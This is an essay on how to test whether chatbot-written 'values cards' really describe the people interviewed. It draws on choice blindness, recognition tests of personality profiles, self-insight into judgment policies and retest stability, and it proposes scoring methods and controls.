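Outside these two experiments, the evidence for lasting change is mixed. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that accepting a swapped photograph of a face affected people's later choices and made the face seem more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also found an immediate change in preferences, but Strandberg and colleagues report that it had disappeared a week later. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although an earlier experiment in Sweden had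 found one.

Many people may have fairly stable attitudes but not check carefully whether a statement with their name on it matches them. This seems more likely than the other explanation, that people who can defend either side of an issue have no settled attitude for a card to capture. Hall and colleagues consider that explanation but are reluctant to conclude that half of the Swedish population has no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The later experiments support their caution, because the unaltered answers barely changed on average over a week.

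This makes it risky to ask participants whether they endorse a card after they have defended it. Someone who explains to a chatbot why a slightly wrong card suits them might come to agree with it more, and a later survey would then partly measure the card's influence.

### What a single question can miss

Asking participants only "Does this card reflect you?" can produce a high endorsement rate even when many cards contain errors. Suppose one in five cards has a line that is wrong for its owner, and everybody approves the cards that are right. If people catch half of the wrong lines, which is roughly how often they corrected reversed moral attitudes, the endorsement rate will be 90%. If they catch only 9%, as in Wu's experiment, it will be 98%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and it isn't clear which detection rate would apply to values cards. People probably care more about a card than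 about an AI's answer to a question about Lucifer, but they didn't write the card, whereas Hall's participants had marked their own answers.

A few changes to the question would help. Participants could judge each line separately, since Forer's students were more critical of single statements than of the whole sketch. They could say how confident they are that a line fits them, and whether it fits most people they know just as well, which Greene's students were able to judge. They could also explain why they approved a line, because people sometimes give reasons that match their own view even after accepting a statement that differs from it.

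A project could also measure the problem directly by replacing one line on some cards with its opposite, or with a line from a stranger's card, and counting how many people approve the replacement. The researchers would have to point out the replacement afterwards and remove it. Otherwise, if Strandberg's results carry over, some participants would come to believe it.

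## Picking one's own description out of a set

Forer's students each read one sketch and had nothing to compare it with. In a recognition test, participants pick their own description out of a set. Agreeing with whatever sounds true doesn't help them, because most of the options will sound true. They also don't have to estimate what other people are like, which people do unreliably. In several experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, participants rated a general sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general.

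Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the Stars*, had 52 college students fill in a personality questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, and give their time and place of birth. Three weeks later, each student read two summaries based on the questionnaire, their own and another student's, and two based on computer-generated astrological charts, again their own and another student's. The students tended to accept both kinds as accurate, so accuracy ratings alone would have made astrology look credible too. When they had to pick their own, they did no better than guessing with the charts, but 80% picked the right questionnaire summary, according to the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2012), in *Psychology vs Astrology*.

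### Building and scoring the test

Suppose researchers have interviewed 100 people and written a values card for each. Some weeks later, they show each person five cards in random order, including the person's own, and ask which best describes what guides their choices. Asking which card came from their interview would test their memory instead. Someone who guesses will pick their own card one time in five. With only two cards, a guess would be right half the time, so a correct answer would be weaker evidence, but ten cards would be tiring to read.

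The score needs a correction for lucky guesses. Assume that some people recognise their card and that everyone else guesses. The share who recognise it is then:

corrected score = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If 60 of the 100 people choose correctly, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. We would expect this score if 50 people knew their card and the other 50 guessed, with 10 of them guessing correctly. A score of 0 means people did no better than guessing, and 1 means everyone chose correctly.

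The assumption is crude because people often know a little. Someone who can rule out one of three cards and then guesses between the other two will be right half the time. A group of such people would score 0.25 even though none of them recognised their card.

The test should also be double-blind, so that neither the participants nor the person running the session knows which card is whose. A good model is the astrology experiment in Carlson (1983), *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, which *Nature* published in 1985. Carlson asked people to pick out the description that an astrologer had written based on their birth chart. To check whether people can recognise descriptions of themselves at all, Carlson also asked them to pick out their own results from the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items.

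An assistant gave each participant a code number, and a professor kept the list of names from Carlson until all the data had been collected. The astrologers typed their descriptions under the same headings and left out anything about age. Values cards already share a format, but a researcher would still have to remove giveaways, such as the words "ChatGPT should" at the start of only some cards.

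Each participant in Carlson's control group saw the same three profiles as someone in the main group, but none of the three was their own. Such controls show whether a profile attracts people who have no reason to recognise it. If all the options come from the same pool, differences in appeal should even out over many sets. They won't if the researcher writes or alters the distractors, because the real card may be better written. In that case, the rate at which controls pick the real card should replace chance in the formula.

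### Which cards to put beside the real one

A recognition score means little without knowing what the distractors were. Four kinds would be practical for values cards.

| Distractor | What people must notice to choose correctly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random card | Often just the topic | Even a vague card can pass |
| A card from the same scenario | What they care about within the topic | Some of these cards may fit almost as well |
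| A near neighbour, meaning one of the most similar cards | Fine differences in what they attend to | A wrong choice may not be a mistake |
| Their own card with one criterion changed | Whether that criterion is theirs | The altered card may read awkwardly |

Choosing the other cards at random makes the test too easy in a project like MGE. Someone who talked about a child's homework can find their card among four about abortion without reading any of the criteria. Using cards from the same scenario removes the topic as a clue, and comparing the two scores shows how much the topic helped. If people scored 0.7 against random cards but 0.1 against cards from the same scenario, their cards would mostly record which question they had answered.

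If the distractors closely resemble the person's own card, the researcher needs that card as the chatbot first drafted it, before any merging with similar cards. A card similar enough to merge with the person's own would be a bad distractor, since a person who chose it might be describing themselves correctly.

The most detailed test of a card asks the person to choose between the original and a version with one criterion changed. In Honest Exchange, for example, a researcher could replace the criterion about openings for the other person to share their view with one about signs that the other person is losing interest. Both are sensible things to watch for in a conversation, so a person who picks the original has noticed something more specific than the card's general tone. Controls should choose between the same two versions, in case the original is easier to pick because it is more coherent.

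If the false descriptions reversed everything on the real card, the test would be much less demanding, because a card could pass while getting several details wrong. In the first part of *Jūsų NEO išvada* ("Your NEO Summary"), a Lithuanian study, 269 people judged real questionnaire summaries to be more accurate than inverted ones.

People who see a whole card and rate each line may not judge the lines independently. Carlson asked participants to rank each section of the astrologers' descriptions separately, on topics such as relationships and career. Participants ranked nearly every section of their favourite description first, and Carlson discarded the data because they might not have judged the sections independently. Researchers who want a separate rating for each criterion should therefore mix criteria from several cards and present them one at a time.

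### Why Carlson and Word got different results

Carlson found that people couldn't pick out their own CPI profile. Of 56 participants, 25 (44.6%) chose correctly, but 42% of the controls chose the same profile even though it wasn't theirs. Carlson asked Harrison Gough, the psychologist who wrote the CPI, to look for any experiment in which people had recognised accurate descriptions of themselves, and Gough found none.

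A few years later, Word's master's thesis, *Eeny, Meeny, Miny, Mo* (1988), reported the opposite result for the same inventory. Of 64 psychology undergraduates, 37 picked their own profile out of three. A close friend or relative of each student also chose independently, and 45.3% of them picked the student's profile.

For the students, the correction gives (0.578 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.37, as expected if about 24 of the 64 recognised their profile and 13 of the other 40 guessed correctly. Word's result is clearly better than chance, but it is also consistent with most students not recognising their profile.

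| Who chose | Options | Correct | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson: 56 people, own CPI profile | 3 | 44.6% | 0.17 |
| Carlson: 50 controls, someone else's profile | 3 | 42.0% | 0.13 |
| Word: 64 students, own CPI profile | 3 | 57.8% | 0.37 |
| Word: 64 friends or relatives, the student's profile | 3 | 45.3% | 0.18 |
| Wyman and Vyse: 52 students, own NEO summary | 2 | 80% | 0.60 |

Carlson's controls got a corrected score of 0.13 although they had nothing to recognise. If their 42% replaces one in three as the baseline, Carlson's main group scores only 0.05, while Word's students still score 0.27.

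The two results may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A gap of 13 percentage points between groups this small could easily be luck. Carlson calculated that the true recognition rate could be as high as 57%, almost the same as the rate Word found. Carlson's participants also did somewhat better than the one in three expected by chance, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but Carlson had decided in advance to require 2.5.

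There are also reasons to expect Carlson's participants to do worse. They had to compare graphs of 18 personality scales with the help of a written guide. Carlson thought some might have struggled with the graphs, and others might have avoided a profile because it showed traits they didn't want to admit to. Carlson also suggested that the CPI may not measure the qualities people know themselves by, or that people may be unable to recognise accurate descriptions of themselves at all. Word's result counts against this last explanation. It also weakens the one about the CPI, because Word used the same inventory.

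Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, adds that profiles drawn at random can be hard to tell apart. An astrologer who received some of them noticed that the three were "often quite similar". Ertel also suspects that the participants didn't try very hard. This is plausible, because they had volunteered for an experiment on astrology, and about a third of them made their choices at home. Ertel considered Carlson's verdict against astrology untenable, but these criticisms of the CPI test hold up whatever one thinks of astrology.

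The scores fit the idea that people recognise themselves more easily in simpler material, but there are too few studies to call this even a best guess.

 The summaries in Wyman and Vyse's experiment covered only five dimensions, and their students did best.

Results from the same students also show why corrected scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. When the students were asked to pick the best match from all four summaries, 55% chose their own questionnaire summary, 35% chose one of the astrological summaries and 10% chose the other student's questionnaire summary. The corrected score fell from 0.60 to 0.40 because the astrological summaries appealed to many students, even though they contained nothing the students had reported about themselves.

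### Remembering the interview

People can pick out their own card because they remember the conversation, even if the card describes them badly. Currey, an astrologer, argues in a critique also titled *Science versus the Stars* that people easily recognise a report that repeats their own answers. Someone who has just said on a questionnaire that they are confident at parties will expect to see a high score for being outgoing. The problem is worse for values cards because they can contain the person's own phrases, and the person has already read, edited and approved them.

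Participants in *AI and My Values* noticed such clues. One recognised "the exact words" in an answer that a language model had written in their voice. Another felt that an answer was personal because it mentioned national parks and a fear of heights. Neither clue shows that the model understood what they valued.

Waiting before asking people to pick out their own description helps only partly. Wyman and Vyse waited three weeks, and Carlson's participants typically waited eight to ten weeks, but people can remember a striking story for much longer. A long delay also gives their values time to change.

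Rewording the cards is a better control. A language model or an editor rewrites every card in the same plain style, removing distinctive phrases and personal details but keeping the criteria. The distractors need rewriting too, or the person's own card will stand out. Someone who hasn't seen the results should then check that each rewritten card means the same as the original.

Researchers could give half the participants cards with the original wording and the other half reworded cards. If the corrected score were 0.6 with the original wording and 0.2 with the new wording, most of the apparent recognition would have come from the wording. Researchers could also write the cards after the interviews and first show them in the test, so that nobody could remember reading their own. Participants would then have to wait until after the test to correct their cards.

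Word's friends and relatives are another kind of control, because they hadn't filled in the student's questionnaire and so couldn't choose by remembering the answers. Their corrected score of 0.18 is low, but it suggests that the profiles contained something other people could see in the students.

### Comparing profiles drawn from a month of chats

*AI and My Values* was a January 2026 study of 20 people in their twenties, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. The participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages on average. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire measuring 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature. In a later interview, they judged a language model's interpretation of this material.

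Participants first rated the four personas' unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions the participants had written themselves, such as what love means to them, the persona based on their chats averaged 4.83, the one based on their questionnaire 4.62, the random one 3.70 and the opposite one 2.27.

The questionnaire persona is the most informative because the model worked from 19 numbers and none of the participant's own words. Its lead of almost a full point over the random persona therefore can't come from familiar phrases. The chat persona's smaller lead over the questionnaire persona might reflect familiar wording, since the ratings combined what an answer said with how it sounded.

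Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values. One showed their own questionnaire results, and the other showed the results when the model answered the same questionnaire on their behalf, using only the chats. Fifteen people thought their own results represented them better, and five preferred the model's version.

Both charts in this blind comparison described the same person, so it didn't test recognition. The result suggests that the model's chart usually fitted people's self-image less well than their own answers did. It doesn't show whether people could tell the model's chart of them from its chart of someone else. The researchers could have tested this by showing each person the model's chart of them among its charts of other participants.

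The five exceptions show that a person's own answers aren't a perfect standard. One had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Korean respondents tend to choose middle answers and that the model had taken a position more often. But many of those who preferred their own results pointed out that Day had seen only a small part of their lives.

The interviews also show why people should choose before they see any explanation. One participant had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, while the model rated it 2 because he never talked about it. After reading the model's reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him that he didn't care about the topic because he hadn't mentioned it.

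### A test of whether people live by a value

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn a value's path of attention only by enacting that value. If so, people who live by a value should be better than people who merely admire it at telling its real criteria from plausible substitutes. Researchers could check this with a recognition test.

A researcher could start with a card that neither group has seen, such as Honest Exchange, and show everyone only the title and summary. Participants would then choose between the original list of criteria and several lists with one criterion changed. Since the original came from someone else's interview, nobody could pick it out by remembering their own words.

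The researcher would have to sort people into the two groups before showing them any of the lists. Asking them whether they live by the value wouldn't be enough, because people who only admire it might also say yes. Friends could report how each person behaves in conversations, or each person could describe recent times they noticed that their words might mislead. Both groups should also take the test with a value that neither lives by, in case one group is better at this kind of puzzle.

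If Klingefjord and colleagues are right, people who practise honest exchange should do better than admirers on that card but not on the other one. If admirers do just as well, then either people can learn a path of attention from hearing about it or the card doesn't describe the path accurately. The first explanation is plausible, because GPT-4 can write convincing lists of what an honest person attends to and presumably learned to do so from text. A participant might also learn this from reading a few good novels.

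### Self-image and actual choices

Someone who picks a reworded card out of five from the same scenario has given good evidence that the card is specific to them and fits their self-image, which is considerably more than an endorsement shows. But the test doesn't examine the person's choices. Suppose a manager interrupts people in every meeting but sincerely believes that they listen to their staff. They will tell the chatbot that they listen, receive a card about listening and pick it out easily a month later.

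The personality studies have the same limit, because a CPI profile summarises what people reported about themselves. Word concluded that students' self-perception corresponded to their CPI description, which is a claim about two views of the self rather than about behaviour.

Asking friends to choose is a slightly better test, since they have seen some of what the person does. But friends can share the person's mistaken picture of themselves. In Word's study, 34 of the 64 pairs agreed on a profile, but only 29 of the friends chose the right one, so in at least five pairs the student and the friend must have chosen the same stranger's profile.

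A failed test is hard to interpret too. Carlson declined to count people's failure to recognise their astrological descriptions as evidence against astrology, because they had also failed to recognise their CPI profiles. A values project could add a second set containing a description that people ought to recognise, such as a summary of their own questionnaire answers. If they picked out the summary but not their card, the card would probably be a poor self-description. It could still be right about what guides their choices, because people don't always recognise an accurate account of how they decide.

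## Recognising a policy computed from one's own choices

The personality profiles that Carlson and Word used summarised what people had said about themselves. Researchers can also compute a description from a person's decisions. They estimate the person's judgment policy, the weights the person gives to different features when deciding, and later ask the person to pick it out from other people's policies. Someone who succeeds knows something about how they choose, even if they could not have put it into words.

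### How decisions become weights

Suppose Ana and Ben are each looking for a flat, and both care about rent, light and distance from work. A researcher shows them the same four flats and asks how likely they would be to take each one, from 0 to 100.

| Flat | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, dark, far | 70 | 45 |
| Expensive, light, far | 45 | 70 |
| Expensive, dark, near | 55 | 55 |
| Cheap, light, near | 90 | 90 |

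Ana's average is 80 for the two cheap flats and 50 for the two expensive ones, so a low rent adds 30 points. The same comparison gives 5 points for light and 15 for a short distance. If we rescale these to add up to 100, Ana's weights are 60 for rent, 10 for light and 30 for distance. Ben's are 10, 60 and 30.

Comparing averages works here because the four flats are balanced: half of the cheap ones are light, half of the light ones are near, and so on. For less tidy sets, researchers use multiple linear regression, which assumes that

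predicted score = constant + (weight 1 × rent) + (weight 2 × light) + (weight 3 × distance)

and finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the scores the person gave. With only four flats, one careless answer would distort every weight, so real studies use many more cases.

### Stating weights and recognising them

People are not very good at describing how much weight they give to different pieces of information. Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), reviews earlier studies in which people's stated policies consistently fitted their judgements less well than policies computed from those judgements. People tend to understate the weight they give to the few features that drive their decisions and overstate the weight they give to the rest. In a 1970 experiment by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants reported using all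 four pieces of information they had, but only 26% did.

Doctors make the same mistake. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995), family doctors around Plymouth rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients, then rated how much each of the 13 facts they had about a patient influenced them. Diabetes and a family history of heart disease both got a median rating of 7 out of 10. Yet diabetes made 20 of the 33 doctors with usable data significantly more likely to prescribe, while family history did so for only 7. Doctors who said they ignored a fact usually had, but those who said they used one may or may not have done so.

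People seem to know more about their own policies when asked to recognise them than when asked to state them. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty had 40 accounting students assess jobs that varied on 19 attributes. The students' stated weights matched their computed weights poorly, with an average correlation of 0.20 for ratings collected before the task and 0.44 for those collected after it (1 would be a perfect match). But when the students looked through everyone's computed policies, they picked out their own far more often than expected by chance.

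Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, repeated the test with 77 students who judged possible roommates. Each student saw either 6 or 12 attributes per roommate. In half of the versions the attributes varied independently, and in the others they were correlated as in real life. Two weeks later, a significant number of students recognised their own policies. They did best with 12 independent attributes, the version in which their judgements differed most from one another. In three of the four versions, they recognised their stated weights more easily than the computed ones. Reilly and Doherty suggested that students may have remembered some of the numbers they had written down.

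### Why recognition can succeed where description fails

Describing a policy requires people to turn a vague sense of what matters into numbers, which they have little practice doing. In the research Harries reviews, people generally don't notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4 in data, and call correlations of 0.6 or 0.8 small. A list of other people's policies gives them something to compare with. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a fair test of awareness should give people good cues for recalling what they know, and a chart of one's own weights is a much better cue than a blank form.

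Recognising a policy also requires less precision than stating weights. Suppose Ana divides 100 points into 40 for rent, 30 for light and 30 for distance, but the policy computed from her choices is 60, 10 and 30. She has tripled the weight of light, but her description is still closer to her own policy than to Ben's (10, 60, 30), so she will probably pick the right one.

If Cara's policy is added, with computed weights of 45, 25 and 30, it fits Ana's description better than Ana's own policy does, and she will probably choose it. Her self-knowledge has not changed, so the result here also depends on the distractors. That may be why the roommate test worked best when the students differed most. Harries therefore doubts that Reilly and Doherty's results show any more self-insight than stated weights do.

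### Thirty-two family doctors

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries and colleagues, 2000) reports a recognition test on 32 British family doctors, which Harries's thesis describes in more detail. The doctors had judged imaginary patients for a cholesterol-lowering drug and for a drug to prevent migraine, and had stated how much each fact influenced them. About ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of computed policies, one of which was their own. They picked the three most likely to be theirs and ranked them, then did the same with 12 stated policies. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart in the three picks 25% of the time and rank it first about 8% of the time.

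| Decision | Type of policy | Own policy among the three picks | Own policy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug | Computed | 17 of 30 (57%) | 7 of 30 |
| Cholesterol drug | Stated | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 |
| Migraine drug | Computed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 5 of 30 |
| Migraine drug | Stated | 12 of 30 (40%) | 6 of 30 |

All four rates of including the right chart are above chance. After a correction for guessing, about four in ten doctors seem to have recognised their computed policy for the cholesterol drug, and two in ten for the migraine drug. The experimenter might have known which chart was right for the first eight doctors and unintentionally given it away, but these doctors did no better than the others.

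Surprisingly, doctors were no better at identifying their stated policies than their computed ones. A stated policy is what the doctor believed, in the doctor's own numbers, so it should have been easier to identify. Stated policies may have been easier to identify for the cholesterol drug, where 12 doctors ranked their stated policy first and only 7 ranked their computed one first, but the numbers are small. Some doctors' policies may also have changed over the ten months. When Harries had 30 of the doctors judge cholesterol patients again, the computed policies of ten no longer correlated significantly with their earlier ones. Some of these ten may have failed to recognise a policy they no longer followed.

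Harries's results also suggest a way to pass the test without self-knowledge. Doctors who picked out their own stated policies tended to have policies that resembled the others in the set. If similarity only made the task harder, the opposite should have happened. One explanation Harries offers is that doctors chose the policy closest to a shared professional ideal, so those who had stated something close to that ideal ten months earlier were right without remembering what they had said. A values project would have the same problem if participants chose whichever policy seemed most admirable, but a control group like Carlson's would reveal this.

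### Looking at information and using it

Harries and colleagues' other experiment may explain what the doctors did know. They had 30 doctors judge patients on a computer that hid each fact until the doctor chose to reveal it. This let them measure how often a doctor looked at a fact separately from how much it changed the doctor's decisions.

Doctors' ratings of how much each fact influenced them were closer to how often they looked at it than to how much they used it. Harries compared these measures for 19 doctors, leaving out the ten whose policies had changed and one whose decisions the regression described badly. On average, the ratings correlated 0.65 with how often the doctors looked at each fact and 0.46 with its computed weight. The ratings came from the earlier session, and their correlation with that session's weights was slightly higher, at 0.55.

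So doctors may have answered a question about influence by reporting what they had paid attention to. But Harries points out that what doctors looked at and how they rated it could have a common cause. A doctor who learned in medical school that family history matters might look it up and rate it highly for that reason, whether or not it affects the prescription.

This distinction matters for values cards because they list what a person attends to. If the doctors are typical, a card could be accurate about attention and still be a poor guide to choices. For example, a parent whose card mentions moments when a child becomes curious may notice every such moment and still send the child back to the homework each time. Someone who used the card to predict that parent's decisions would usually be wrong.

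Two people can also attend to the same thing and respond in opposite ways. In the study by Evans and colleagues, 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe the cholesterol drug to smokers, and 3 were significantly more likely to. Some of those who prescribed it less to smokers thought treatment would be wasted on them, and others hoped withholding it would persuade the patient to quit. A card that read only "whether the patient smokes" would fit all 14 doctors. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 rule was to merge cards that lead to the same choices, which would keep the two groups' cards separate, but its 2024 rule was to merge cards when people pay attention to the same things, which could combine them.

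Values cards are usually more informative than this because their wording implies a direction. "Chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge" suggests that the person will take some of them. But the card leaves out how much the person will give up to do so, such as a promotion they might lose by admitting ignorance.

The regression would also miss a policy that works by bringing options to mind, like the one behind the witty remark in Edelman's example, because it measures how people judge options that a researcher has already written. A study that asked a person to rate ready-made remarks might find a weight near zero for a value that guides many of that person's conversations.

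### Errors in either estimate

Studies of self-insight usually treat the computed policy as the truth and blame any mismatch on the person. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that the computed policy and the one the person reports are both estimates. The researcher uses statistics to reconstruct how someone decides, and the person does the same from what they know of themselves, so either could be wrong.

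Rakow used the standard regression to analyse predictions made by a formula instead of a person. The formula used seven facts about university applicants to predict whether they would get a place, but only five came out as significant. A person who had used the same formula and truthfully reported all seven would have seemed to overstate how much information they used, which is the error researchers usually attribute to people. Some of the doctors who said they considered family history may likewise have been right about an effect too small for the analysis to detect.

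The regression can also have the wrong form. It assumes that a good score on one feature can make up for a bad score on another, but Ana might reject every flat above a certain rent and then compare the rest. Asking her to divide 100 points would force her to misdescribe what she does. Harries tested whether the linear model was responsible for the doctors' overrating of some facts and concluded that it was not, but it might be for other people and other decisions.

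Rakow's objection makes a failed recognition test hard to interpret, because the person may have been shown a bad estimate of their policy. A success is easier to interpret, because random errors in the weights make a chart harder to recognise. Someone who still picks out their own chart more often than a control group does probably knows something about how they choose.

Recent work supports Rakow's point about the form of the model. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report their weights. The researchers allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, as well as the standard model, in which people add up weighted attributes. The standard model was the best fit for only 40% of participants.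 Stated weights and weights computed from choices correlated 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The conditions also helped, since participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their weights straight after choosing. Still, the older studies probably underestimated how well people can report their weights.

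Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an outside observer, who earned a bonus for estimating the participant's weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better. The same comparison would be useful in a recognition test. If observers who had seen someone's choices could pick out that person's policy as often as the person could, the person might just be remembering the choices and inferring the policy from them. That would be a legitimate way to know one's own policy, but it would be little evidence of whether the person could have described it in an interview beforehand.

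A thesis by Farber (2026) seems to point the other way. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% had the same attribute at the top of their ranking and their computed policy. About 11% would match by chance if every attribute were equally likely to come first. People may know less about how they choose food, but 27 choices are also very few for estimating nine weights. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to measure each person's weights accurately. Before testing anyone's recognition, a researcher could check how reliable each policy is by computing it from half of the person's choices and seeing whether it predicts the other half.

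### Bringing the card into the test

Even a perfect score in this test would show only that people know their own policies, not that their values cards contain that knowledge, because the test doesn't use the cards. An interviewer could still write a bad card for someone who knows exactly how they choose.

A researcher could close this gap by having strangers match cards to policies. Participants would each get a card from an interview, then rate 100 replies to people asking for advice. The replies would vary in features the cards mention, such as how precise the reply is, whether it admits uncertainty and whether it asks for the other person's view. A stranger would read one card and try to pick, out of five policies, the one computed from its owner's ratings. Other strangers would choose from the same five without a card, to show how often people pick that policy anyway.

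If the card didn't help, testing whether owners recognise their own policies could help to explain why. Owners who recognised them would have had knowledge that the interview failed to capture. If owners couldn't recognise them, a better interview might not help, because the owners may not have known how they choose, or the regression may have got their policies wrong.

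## Repeating the interview to test stability

The tests so far have used one card per person, as if a second interview would have produced the same card. If it wouldn't have, a stranger may fail to match a card to its owner's choices just because that interview happened to produce a poor card. Retesting a questionnaire is simple, because people circle a number twice and the researcher correlates the numbers. Two interviews will almost never produce the same text, so the researcher has to judge how similar the two cards are and work out why they differ.

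### Four reasons for two cards to differ

Suppose a parent's first card is about noticing what makes a child curious, and a second card, a few weeks later, is about keeping promises to a child. The parent may have changed, or may just have been tired that evening and answered differently. They may have told a different story, about a cancelled fishing trip instead of a computer project. Or the language model may have picked out different things from much the same conversation.

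Drafting is the easiest of these to isolate, because the model can write a second card from the saved transcript without involving the parent again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists reasons why a model's output varies between identical runs: the model samples its words partly at random, the computer's arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable, and companies update models without announcing it. Researchers still need to repeat the drafting even if they set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. They also have to make sure that the provider isn't returning a stored copy of the first answer.

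Testing for the other three reasons requires more interviews. A researcher could interview everyone twice, a week apart. In the second interview, a randomly chosen half would talk about the same incident again, while the rest would be free to choose any incident. A third interview would follow after six months. The percentages here are invented.

| Cards compared | What can make them differ | Criteria that recur |
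|---|---|---|
| Two drafts from one transcript | Drafting | 90% |
| Two interviews a week apart, same story | Drafting and that day's conversation | 80% |
| Two interviews a week apart, any story | The above and the choice of story | 60% |
| Two interviews six months apart, any story | The above and changes in the person | 50% |

Half of the criteria were missing after six months, but 40% were already missing after a week. Without the one-week interview, researchers might conclude that people's values change quickly. Subtracting the one-week figure leaves 10 percentage points as an estimate of the change in values, but this estimate is rough because someone whose values have changed may also pick a different story for that reason.

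The chatbot improvises its follow-up questions, so its side of the conversation can also differ between interviews. The researcher should at least keep the opening question, the prompts and the model version the same. In a project like MGE, the comparison should also use the cards as first drafted. Otherwise, the merging software could show the participant the same existing card both times and make the interview look more reliable than it is.

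Life-story research shows why the early retest matters. In *Continuity and change in the life story*, McAdams, Bauer and colleagues (2006) had college students write about ten key scenes from their lives, then repeat the task after three months and again after three years. Only 22.5% of the events recurred after three months and 17.2% after three years, according to *How stable is the personal past?* (Köber and Habermas, 2017), so nearly all the turnover had happened by the first retest.

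McAdams's students were more consistent in how they told their stories than in which events they described. Their accounts showed substantial continuity in how positive and complex they were, and moderate continuity in themes such as personal growth. This is encouraging for values cards, because a person may express the same concern through different stories. For example, the parent's two cards could both come from a wish to take the child seriously.

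### Scoring how alike two cards are

A researcher could ask raters who know nothing about the participants to read a card from the first round of interviews and pick the same person's card out of five from the second round. The correction for guessing is the same as in a recognition test. But raters could match a person's two cards even if the cards have little in common, because they only need to be more alike than strangers' cards are. Raters might also succeed by noticing an unusual phrase.

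Coding each criterion separately gives more detail. Two coders independently check whether each criterion on the first card has an equivalent on the second, and the score is the share of criteria that do. Köber and Habermas used a similar method for life stories, with written rules about how much of an event a person had to mention for it to count as repeated. Their coders agreed almost perfectly, but it is easier to tell whether two life stories both mention starting high school than whether "moments of curiosity" means the same as "signs of real interest".

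Coders may also match cards from a person's two interviews because the cards name criteria that many people share. In *Agreement between the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life*, 101 patients each named the five areas of life that mattered most to them, and more than half named physical health, family and partnership. Lists from different patients would often overlap, so a researcher has to compare the score for the same person's cards with the score for different people's cards.

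Software can compare the texts instead, by turning each card into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists are. This is inexpensive and gives the same result every time. But cards from the same chatbot share a style and often a topic, so they all score as similar. The software may also miss a small difference that reverses the advice. For example, "moments when a child needs firmer limits" and "moments when a child needs looser limits" share most of their words but would often lead a parent to do opposite things.

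The fourth method is to check whether both cards imply the same choices. Readers get one card each and predict what its owner would do in, say, 50 situations, and the researcher counts how often the predictions from the two cards agree. This method comes closest to testing what a values card is for. But predictions can agree even when the cards differ, because most people would make the same choice in an easy situation. Readers may also fill gaps in a vague card with their own common sense, and a language model acting as the reader would fill them the same way each time.

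Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, show that a raw agreement rate can be misleading. They had people choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. In the larger of their two studies, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people.

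Boerstler and colleagues also simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without mistakes. Models fitted to different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, because a model fitted to a few dozen choices is never exact. Real people's 80% should therefore be compared with 73% and 89% rather than 0% and 100%. The 73% came from more accurate models, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, so people probably resemble themselves somewhat more than the seven-point gap suggests.

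If a project can use only one method, coding the criteria is probably the best choice, as long as it includes strangers' cards and the coders don't know which cards belong together. Coding shows which parts of a card recur, so the project could keep those and drop the rest.

### Retest figures for questionnaires, rankings and stories

No retest of values cards has been published, so the nearest evidence comes from other ways of asking people what they value. In *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, 184 people answered a values questionnaire twice, five weeks apart, and the correlations for its four parts were between 0.60 and 0.69. The paper cites average correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 for two measures of values based on the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People in these studies answered identical questions both times, so a free conversation with a chatbot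 will probably produce less stable results.

A correlation shows only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. In *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004) had 298 students rate the importance of their life goals six times over four years. The students' relative positions were very stable, yet the average importance of most goals changed. If every participant in a values project came to care less about achievement, the retest correlation could still be perfect.

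Rankings are less stable when the options are close. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon ranked cards describing states of health twice, three to four weeks apart. All of them put the best state on top both times, but six swapped the two worst. A retest that asked only about the top card would have made the participants look perfectly reliable.

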